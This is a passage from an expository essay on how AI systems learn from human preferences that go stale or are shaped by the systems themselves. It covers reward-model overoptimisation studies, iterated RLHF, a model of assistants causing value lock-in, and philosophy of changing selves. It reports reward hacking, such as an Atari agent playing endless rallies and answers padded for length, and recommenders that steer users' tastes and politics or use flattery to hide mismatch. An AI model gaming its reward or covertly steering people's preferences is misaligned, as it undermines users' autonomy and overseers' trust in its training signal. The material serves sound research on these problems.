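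These figures don't measure how badly AI has distorted the record. A restaurant review would count as AI-edited even if its writer used a chatbot only to correct the grammar and the review still said exactly what they thought.

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of whether people have changed, because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They used words with similar past usage to estimate how often people would have said the words ChatGPT uses unusually often if it had never been released. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Its use later fell to 15% below the estimate, as the public began to recognise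 it as a sign of AI writing, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than estimated.

The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

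The experiment shows that a person's own words can reflect a system's influence, which a designer couldn't remove by filtering out AI-written text. It doesn't show that chatbots change people's values, because choosing "mug" over "cup" hardly matters and the experiment measured the effect only minutes later.

A designer could avoid ChatGPT's influence by using only records from before the end of 2021. But recommender systems already determined much of what people saw by then, and the newest of those records would now be about five years old.

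## What goes wrong as the evidence ages

Even records that no AI system has influenced become less reliable with age, because the system using them meets situations the records never covered, or because people have changed since they made the recorded choices. Staleness is the growing mismatch that results.

Suppose a video site adds interactive films after freezing its model of the documentary viewer. The records contain no clicks on interactive films, so the model's predictions about them are guesses, even if the viewer's tastes haven't changed. If the viewer instead gets tired of documentaries, the model is wrong about something it used to predict well. Both problems make predictions worse, but a designer could tell them apart by asking some of the original questions again. If people give the same answers as before and the model still mispredicts their choices among new options, the records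 don't cover those options well enough. If people answer the old questions differently, they have probably changed, although some of the difference will be noise, since people don't always answer the same moral question the same way twice.

### Training past the edge of the data

The evidence can stop covering a system's behaviour even if the world doesn't change, because training changes that behaviour. People compared answers from an earlier version of the system. As training pushes the policy towards higher scores, it produces answers unlike any they judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate how much those people would like them.

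Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they first scaled reward models up to Atari games and simulated robots. In their method, people compare clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and continue to compare new clips as the agent improves. To test whether the new comparisons mattered, they also trained agents only on comparisons gathered at the start. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

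The comparisons in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so the preferences stayed the same throughout. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained very little evidence about winning. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised against those smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest.

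They measured how far each policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much its answers differ from those of the original policy. If d is the square root of that divergence, the change in the true score is approximately

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. To see the shape of the best-of-n curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are values chosen for illustration:

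| Distance d | Answers to choose from | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Searching beyond 150 answers makes the result worse, and searching 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a designer who watches only that score will think the answers are still improving. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searching 60,000.

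Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to selecting answers that scored well partly by luck. If the reward model's errors have the same variance as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. If the errors have three times that variance, it is only half a point better. Errors like these shrink the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues think the eventual decline comes mainly from training that produces answers unlike those in the reward model's data. For example, longer answers might always be better among those the judges saw, so the reward model learns to favour length, and training then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

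Some obvious fixes did little in their experiments. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, which is standard in chatbot training, worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger policy started with a higher true score, but that score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the true score.

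### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Training repeatedly on old evidence is a poor substitute for collecting more. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons, the true score after optimisation didn't change, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance.

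Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what a fixed dataset can support. If a policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point and the dataset contains M comparisons, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The log M term reflects how slowly the best answer in the dataset improves as comparisons are added. The paper models the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. The dataset has no information about an answer that appears in none of its comparisons, so choosing that answer is no better on average than choosing at random. The most a policy can do is pick the best answer that does appear. M comparisons contain at most 2M answers, and the expected maximum of many such draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

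If the achievable gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore raise it by only about 40%. The limit also suggests how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. A designer who uses a better optimiser to go further on the same dataset gains nothing more and risks over-optimisation.

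They tested the prediction over that range of dataset sizes, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence that returns diminish steeply is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

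The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing yet about which answers are good. This assumption fits evidence collected before training, but not comparisons collected each round on whatever answers the latest policy favours. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

### Refreshing the comparisons

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much new rounds of feedback would help. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score should be βd log k higher than with a single round. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd, and sixteen would add only twice as much as four. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

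In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a fixed judge compared its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model. With only the first round's data, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted training from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

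The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones, but this gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as well as fresher data. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping only the comparisons for the latest 1,000 instructions. That still did much better than a single round, so freshness helps even when the amount of data stays the same. It helps less when training continues from the previous round's over-optimised policy instead of restarting, because those policies mostly failed to recover.

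Fresh data isn't always better, though. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on static comparisons from an existing dataset, on comparisons between the model's own latest answers, or on one after the other. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model's answer beat a reference answer, after a correction for length:

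| Model | Before training | One static round | One fresh round | Two static rounds | Static, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

For Llama-3, a second round of training on static data added only 0.1 points, while one on fresh data added 12.8. Zephyr gained more from static data at first and more from fresh data afterwards. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when it trained on its own answers first. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. Until a model has learned the judge's general preferences, it learns most from a diverse set of answers, which an old dataset can supply. After that, it needs high-quality answers close to those it now gives.

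Answers from a different model also seem to be a weak substitute for a model's own. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, tuned EuroLLM-9B on comparisons between answers that another model, aya-3B, had written. The gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative, while training on EuroLLM-9B's own answers worked much better. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers, not to their quality, although aya-3B was also the smaller model.

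Most of these experiments used a fixed program as the judge, so "fresh" data meant the same judge scoring new answers. In an experiment, that judge is right by definition, whatever answers it is given. A designer can't copy this arrangement by freezing a real judge and letting the dataset grow, because that judge would be another reward model trained on old human choices, with the same trouble with unfamiliar answers. People can judge the new answers, but by then the system may have influenced them.

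### A population with assistants

The experiments so far hold people's preferences still. Tomašev and colleagues study what happens when preferences move, using a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point V in a space with many dimensions, and the assistant's model of those values is another point, M. A third point, E, represents the values that currently work best in the person's surroundings. It drifts over time and sometimes jumps. At each step,

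M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

The assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its model and the user, so its evidence is frozen when λ = 0. The user learns from their surroundings at rate w and drifts towards the assistant's model of them at rate α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that an assistant is more convincing when it sticks closely to its model of the user. In the equations, however, α only measures the assistant's influence on the user. Social influence pulls each person towards the average of their neighbours.

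The simulations followed 1,000 people for 10,000 steps by default. When the surroundings drifted, people with more influential assistants ended up further from the values that suited their circumstances. After a sudden shock, populations with high α took longer to recover 90% of their earlier wellbeing, as measured in the model. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, but assistants that learned quickly removed much of the delay. The researchers call the bad outcome "value lock-in".

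The model also has what the paper calls a trust trap. People use the assistant more when it matches their own values, whether or not those values still suit the world. If the user's values and the assistant's become outdated together, they will still match, and the user will have no reason to stop relying on the assistant.

### A slow assistant and a frozen one

We can solve the update rules by hand if we leave out social influence and random exploration and let the surroundings move at a constant speed v.

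Take an assistant that keeps learning, so that λ is above zero. Eventually the surroundings, the user and the assistant's model all move at speed v. The assistant's model moves by λ(V − M) at each step, which must equal v, so

V − M = v/λ

The user also moves by v at each step. The assistant holds them back by α × v/λ, so learning from the surroundings has to supply both amounts:

w(E − V) = v + αv/λ, which gives E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

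Both results match the formulas that Tomašev and colleagues derive. With their default values of α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the delays are as follows:

| Assistant's learning rate λ | Assistant behind user | User behind surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20 steps |
| 0.1 (the default) | 10 steps | 40 steps |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 220 steps |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 2,020 steps |
| 0 (frozen) | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

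Even the default assistant doubles its user's delay. The gap between assistant and user doesn't depend on α, so a company that checks only how well its assistants match their users can't detect how much the assistants delay those users. Flattery would make the problem harder to notice. By the model's formula, people use the assistant 82% of the time at the default drift of 0.002 per step and λ = 0.01. This rises to 98% if flattery hides nine tenths of the squared mismatch from them.

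With a frozen assistant, M stays where it was and no steady delay exists. Suppose the user settles into moving at some speed u. The pull towards the old values grows by αu at each step, and the pull from the surroundings grows by w(v − u). The user's speed is constant only if these balance, so

αu = w(v − u), which gives u = v × w/(w + α)

With the default values, the user moves a third as fast as the surroundings. After 300 steps, the surroundings have moved 0.6 units and the user about 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues don't state this result, but it agrees with their formula for the user's delay, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

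Freezing also keeps users from fully adjusting to a sudden, lasting shock. If the surroundings jump to a new position and stay there, a user with a frozen assistant moves a third of the way and stops. A user whose assistant learns at all eventually reaches the new position. Tomašev and colleagues prove that such a system always settles, and without further change it settles there. In one of their simulations, a strongly influenced population (α = 0.5) appears trapped after a large shock. If the assistants learned at the default rate, the paper's equations imply that the slow part of the recovery takes about 128 steps to get 63% of the way. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, so it shows a long delay but not necessarily a permanent trap.

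An assistant can combine a frozen part with a part that learns. In one extension, the assistant follows its user but is also drawn towards a fixed set of values chosen by its developer. If the two pulls are equally strong, the user changes half as fast as their surroundings in the same calculation. Continual personalisation therefore doesn't remove the effect of a fixed values document. In another extension, the assistant also filters what its user learns about the world. If half of what the user sees comes through a frozen assistant's old picture of them, they change a sixth as fast as their surroundings instead of a third as fast.

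The surroundings may depend on people too, since institutions respond to what the public wants. Tomašev and colleagues add a rate κ at which E moves towards the population's average values. If outside pressure alone would move the surroundings at speed v, they actually move at

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With κ = 0.05 and the other defaults, society changes at a third of the speed that outside pressure would produce. If nobody had an assistant, it would change at half that speed. At λ = 0.01 the fraction falls to a twelfth, and as λ approaches zero, so does the speed. If everyone's assistant were frozen, society would move a short distance and then stop where the pull of the old values exactly offset the pressure for change.

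### What the model takes for granted

All these results treat E as the right place for people to be. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, because surroundings can change for the worse, for example when a society erodes human rights protections. An assistant that held people to their earlier values would then protect them. The same equations would apply, but the delay would be a benefit rather than a harm. Their proof that any influence at all (α above zero) makes people worse off under steady drift therefore depends on the assumption that following the surroundings is good.

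The basic model probably exaggerates the effect of freezing. It keeps α constant even though its own formula implies that people would stop using an assistant that was far enough out of date, and anyone who stopped would presumably escape its pull. The model also assumes that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants and users are alike, and that people change their minds smoothly. It leaves out people who react against advice by moving the other way.

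Differences between people could make matters better or worse. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues locked a tenth of the population into stale assistants. In a random social network, the population followed its surroundings about 10% less well. The drop was much larger when a few people had most of the connections and were the ones with stale assistants.

### How fast values move

The model measures time in steps, and Tomašev and colleagues didn't fit its parameters to surveys, so a designer can't use it to estimate how wrong a five-year-old record is likely to be. That error depends on v, which differs enormously between topics.

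Opinion polls give a rough idea of how quickly old evidence becomes wrong. In Gallup's polls of American adults, support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. The share who wanted abortion to be legal only under certain circumstances was 54% in 1975 and 51% in 2023, although the balance among the rest shifted towards legal abortion. At those average rates, a five-year-old record would be wrong by about 8 points on marriage and by less than half a point on the abortion question. A model that keeps learning but closes only a fifth of the gap each year would be wrong by the same amounts, because its steady lag of v/λ also equals five years of change.

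These figures describe populations, and the individuals in them may have changed less. A national average moves when older people die and younger ones reach adulthood, even if nobody changes their mind. Tomašev and colleagues cite research by Ronald Inglehart suggesting that people's broad priorities reflect how secure life was when they were growing up, with scarcity favouring conformity and stability favouring self-expression. To the extent this is true, a frozen record of one person's priorities would age more slowly than one of a country's. The population model can't represent this difference because nobody in it is born or dies.

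Fashions can change much faster and then reverse, as podcasters' use of "delve" did in the study by Yakura and colleagues. An average over the whole period would miss most of that change, and a record made at the peak would soon have indicated the wrong trend.

When companies add to a dataset for years, the people who train on it may not notice that preferences changed during that time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that ordinary preference training treats a shift in preferences as noise and gives outdated comparisons as much weight as new ones. Their own method discounts the old ones. Suppose 80% of people preferred answer A to answer B in the first half of the records, but only 20% did in the second half. A reward model trained equally on all the records will predict an even split, which is off by 30 percentage points for both periods.

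## Which changes of preference should count

Son and colleagues discount outdated comparisons, which helps only if a system should follow the newer preferences. In the example where most people switched from answer A to answer B, the later judgements are better if A was medical advice that turned out to be dangerous. But the earlier ones may be better if a company spent the intervening year advertising B, and the comparisons would look the same in both cases.

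Choosing a cut-off date therefore means choosing whose judgement has authority. Freezing the evidence gives authority to people's earlier selves, and updating it gives authority to their later ones. Averaging the two still requires someone to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues' eight formal objectives reflect different choices, and all have flaws. Philosophers have studied the same problem in people who make decisions for their own future selves.

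### Weighing past, present and future selves

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) quotes the passage by Derek Parfit on which the example of the reluctant poet is based. As a young man, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. The desire was "not conditional on its own persistence", meaning that he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He did lose the desire, and asked whether it still gave him any reason to write poems.

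Many philosophers think a preference that someone no longer holds doesn't count in its own right. Richard Brandt, for example, thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. If Brandt is right, an old record matters only as evidence of what the person wants now.

Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and worked hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. She owes her university place partly to those sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give her earlier wish some weight. In the same way, a student might consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who gave up a great deal for the student's education. This argument applies only to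 past selves who made sacrifices, so it gives little reason to weigh a viewer's old liking for documentaries.

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of their selves at different times. When they make a decision, they should value each possible outcome by a weighted average:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is how much the self at time 1 values the outcome, α₁ is the weight that self receives, and so on. The weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person averages over the possibilities using the probabilities they assign now. Earlier beliefs need no separate weight, because a rational person's present beliefs already reflect the earlier evidence.

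In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value life in the police at 2 and life in conservation at 6. But police work would change her, and she would come to value that life at 18. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. If her future self has weight α, joining the police scores 2(1 − α) + 18α, while conservation always scores 6:

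| Weight on her future self | Police officer | Conservation officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/3 (equal weights for past, present and future) | 7.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 |

An assistant that froze Aneri's values today would use the top row, and one that judged the choice only by her later values would use the bottom row.

Compromising between the viewer's original and acquired tastes doesn't by itself remove the incentive to influence the viewer. If both tastes get equal weight in the 100-step example, steering scores 40.5, the average of 9 under the original taste and 72 under the acquired one, while leaving the viewer alone scores 40. The recommender has no incentive to steer only if the acquired taste has a weight below about 49%.

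Pettigrew finds few rules that fix the weights, and those are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and values. This would reduce the reward for turning someone into a very different person, as the system does with Bob and the conspiracy theories. But it would also discount the judgement of someone whose education had changed them deeply.

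The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the description only covers whether that person becomes her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it also covers whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0, so the recommendation reverses. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or future self cares about. A system with frozen evidence would struggle to do this, because its records don't show what the person will come to care about.

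### Preferences shaped by constraint and by experience

A weighted average takes each self's values as given, even if something objectionable produced them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described people who stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive, and distinguished this process from deliberately trying to change one's own desires.

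Adaptive preferences can make old evidence misleading from the start. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and how willing they are to take risks or speak up for themselves. Suppose a woman's employer never promotes women, and she has stopped wanting promotion. An assistant that learned her preferences then might keep hiding senior jobs from her after the employer started promoting women. Updating the evidence has a similar problem, since an assistant that hid those jobs from the beginning might leave her content without them.

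Pettigrew considers someone who can either reduce the oppression in the world or change their own values until they no longer mind it. Giving less weight to selves whose values are far from the person's current ones can make reducing the oppression the better choice. But this doesn't help if the person had adapted to the oppression before anyone recorded their preferences.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people value and teach them things they could not have known beforehand. Before such a transformative experience, a person may be unable to tell a system how much they would value the result. Pettigrew's framework treats future values as uncertain facts to which the person can assign probabilities. A system could estimate these probabilities from other people who have become parents, but it might be badly wrong about any particular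 person.

### Judging how the change came about

Earlier and later selves may never agree on whether a change was good, so several proposed tests consider how it happened. Four cases help to compare them. A school makes a bored teenager read novels, and the teenager comes to love them. A betting app uses bonuses to turn an occasional gambler into a daily one. A therapist helps a reluctant client to question a harsh view of themselves. A recommender gradually changes a viewer's politics without telling them. Most people would probably accept the changes in the teenager and the client and object to the other two, but no test reliably gives those verdicts:

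| Condition for accepting the change | Novels | Betting | Therapy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves afterwards | Accepts | Accepts if the gambler has no regrets | Accepts | Accepts |
| The person approves before and after | Rejects | Rejects if the gambler would have objected at first | Rejects | Rejects if the viewer would have objected at first |
| The person would accept the process if they knew about it | Rejects if the teenager can't see the point | Accepts if the gambler expects to stay in control | Depends on how well the client understands it | Usually rejects |
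| The person directs the process and can stop it | Rejects | Unclear | Accepts if the client is free to leave | Unclear |
| The person wants to change in this way | Rejects unless the teenager wants to become a reader | Accepts if the gambler wants to bet more | Rejects until the client wants to change | Accepts if the recommender has created that wish |

The test of approval afterwards comes from a debate about nudges, which change how people see their options without removing any, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off for it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that this is the judgment they would make afterwards, with all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational biases.

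Paul and Sunstein objected that a nudge can change the values people use to judge it. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges someone who wants to remain childless into adopting a child. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. The recommender would also pass if the viewer's new politics made them grateful for the change.

Asking for approval beforehand as well would block the adoption nudge, but Pettigrew argues that this version fails too. In an example from his earlier book, a reader has no preference between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and will be glad to have read whichever they choose. But the bleak novel will leave them so miserable that they will be only faintly glad. Asking only whether the reader approves would miss this difference.

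Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for their consent. Film ratings similarly warn viewers about a film's content. Disclosure would expose the recommender that was secretly changing its viewer's politics. But Ashton and Franklin accept that a person can know about manipulation, understand how it works, and still fall for it. A gambler might read a full account of the betting app's bonuses and get hooked anyway. If Paul is right about transformative experiences, an accurate description of loving novels may also mean little to a teenager who has never enjoyed one.

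Another approach distinguishes reasons from pressure. Nora Ammann (2023), in the series that includes *Premise one*, compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and changes its members' tastes with drugs and coercive persuasion. Of the two, only Daniel controlled the process and could have stopped it. Finley, who becomes obsessed after a recommender serves a stream of jazz videos, falls somewhere between them.

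Compulsory schooling does badly by this standard, but few people think a love of novels acquired there is illegitimate. Some addiction programmes deliberately make leaving hard, yet people may have good reasons to enter one. The test can also miss covert persuasion. A recommender that shows only true and relevant arguments for one party puts no obvious pressure on viewers, but it still steers them by selecting which arguments they see.

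*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, counts a change of preference as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. It also separates regret about an action from regret about values, since someone can regret a bad outcome without having adopted anyone else's values. These criteria suit conversations when users explain their thinking. But successful persuasion can also leave people feeling that their new values are authentically theirs, and Bob might feel that way about his conspiracy theories.

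Ashton and Franklin propose that the system learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. They argue that natural baselines and path-specific objectives can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because "causal analysis alone won't cut it". For example, two viewers might acquire the same taste from the same recommendations, but only one might be pleased.

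This works for a gambler who hates wanting to bet, but not for one who is happy to want it. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change the meta-preference first, which would make a later change to the preference look legitimate. Constraint can also shape meta-preferences, as when someone's upbringing has made them ashamed of a harmless desire. Pettigrew rejects a theory that gives meta-preferences a veto over everything else a person values, because he thinks it gives them too much authority.

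Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose using standards for what a good assistant does instead, agreed on by the people with a stake in them. Such standards might explain why it is acceptable for a teacher to set novels for unwilling pupils but not for a betting company to cultivate gamblers. But whoever writes the standards would still have to make the moral judgement, and the standards can go out of date too.

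### Asking a system to ignore one's later wishes

Sometimes people want their earlier preferences frozen. When Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for junk food, she herself freezes the evidence of her preferences, on one subject and for a reason. If she later tells it to forget the rule and order a burger, Carroll and colleagues think it may be unclear whether the assistant should follow her original preference or respect her present autonomy.

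Pettigrew retells Parfit's well-known example of such a commitment. Pyotr, a young Russian socialist, will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants who farm them. He signs a document that will transfer the land and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it.

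Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man Anna made her promise to, so he cannot release her.

By that reasoning, Alice should be able to cancel her instruction, because she is much the same person on a hungry evening as she was when she gave it. A better argument for refusing to cancel it is that she may not have changed her mind. On Pettigrew's account of temptation, people keep their underlying values, but an urge interferes with acting on them.

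He applies this to Bill, a lifelong atheist who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values are unchanged and that fear is overriding them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God while visiting the Vatican, when she expects to live for many more years. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks we are more inclined to accept her request because her values have changed.

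The assistant should then refuse Alice if she is tempted and obey her if she has changed her mind, but an order for a burger looks the same in both cases. Temptation is less likely if she cancels the rule after breakfast, or because her doctor has told her she no longer needs the diet. She could also have asked for a day's delay before any cancellation took effect, which would protect her from an urge without binding her for years.

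Some commitments need to last much longer. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, knowing that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. If selves with values far from his current ones get less weight, the older Fernando's objection can't decide the matter just by being strong.

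A system can also influence the commitment itself. If a recommender spends ten steps giving a viewer a taste for celebrity clips and then offers to lock in their preferences, the viewer may sincerely accept. An advance commitment is good evidence of what someone wants only if the system neither shaped that preference nor chose a convenient moment to ask.

### Telling learning from noise

People's answers can also change when no AI is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how long they had been waiting, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five valid sessions, usually about two days apart.

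Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. A model that always predicted someone's usual answer would have been wrong that often on these comparisons. Some of the reversals may have occurred within a single session of about 22 minutes, and reversals that quick are unlikely to reflect a considered change of values.

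The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided participants by whether their answers to the repeated questions and their models were each more or less stable than the median.

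Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each participant's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people unstable on both measures, errors clearly grew with time in three of the four tests.

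Finding out why people had changed was much harder. The 196 participants with relatively stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a system should learn from their last session, or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case the first session is better evidence. The same choices fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the cut-off date should be early or late.

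Another 55 people gave unstable answers but kept roughly the same way of deciding, which looks more like noise. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures and substantially changed how much importance they gave to different features. They may still have been forming their views, judging each case separately or answering somewhat at random. They spent less time on each answer than the group of 55, which is weak evidence of carelessness. But across all participants, answers varied more when the choice was difficult, so Keswani and colleagues don't think the instability was only noise.

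The study covered at most two weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so it can't show how moral views change over years or how doctors would decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal why someone's preferences changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

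## Updating the evidence without letting the agent steer it

When people's choices change while a system is serving them, the system may be the cause. Several designs still use new evidence but try to limit what the system can gain by influencing that evidence.

### Relearning at intervals

The simplest compromise is to freeze a model of the viewer's taste, use it for a while, and then replace it with one trained on newer records. Each refresh picks up tastes the viewer got from friends or from growing older, as well as the effects of whatever the system has shown them since the last refresh.

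Whether the system gains from causing those effects depends on how much of the future its training counts. Suppose the 100-step recommender gets a new model every 10 steps, and each new model correctly measures the viewer's current taste. Over the first 10 steps, pushing celebrity clips scores 10 × 0.1 = 1, while serving documentaries scores 4. After the refresh, each clip scores 0.8 under the new model, so 10 steps of clips score 8.

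| What the training adds up | Steer, then serve clips | Serve documentaries throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 1 | 4 |
| Two periods | 9 | 8 |
| All ten periods | 73 | 40 |

A recommender steers the viewer if it is trained to score well over two refresh periods, but not if it is trained to score well only until the next refresh. Refreshing less often doesn't prevent steering. With a single refresh after 50 steps, the recommender can serve documentaries for 40 steps, push clips for 10 and serve clips from then on, which scores 16 + 1 + 40 = 57.

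As Carroll and colleagues point out, an agent can't discover influence that takes longer than the span training covers, so shortening that span keeps the agent from learning slow influence. But no span is safe in every setting. Carroll and colleagues also constructed a case in which influence benefits the agent over a short span, not over a longer one, and then again over a still longer one.

Training can also accidentally reward an agent for effects that last past the next refresh. Suppose a company refreshes the evidence monthly, runs several versions of the agent for three months, and keeps the most engaging one. It has then rewarded effects that last longer than a month, even if each version learned from only one month at a time.

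A refresh can mistake the system's influence for users' own preferences, even when training never rewarded that influence. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated users who chose partly by their own tastes and partly by following a recommender, and periodically retrained the recommender on those choices. When users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, each user's consumption became less varied over time, with every recommender and dataset. This leaves the next model with less evidence of users' other tastes, even if their tastes haven't narrowed.

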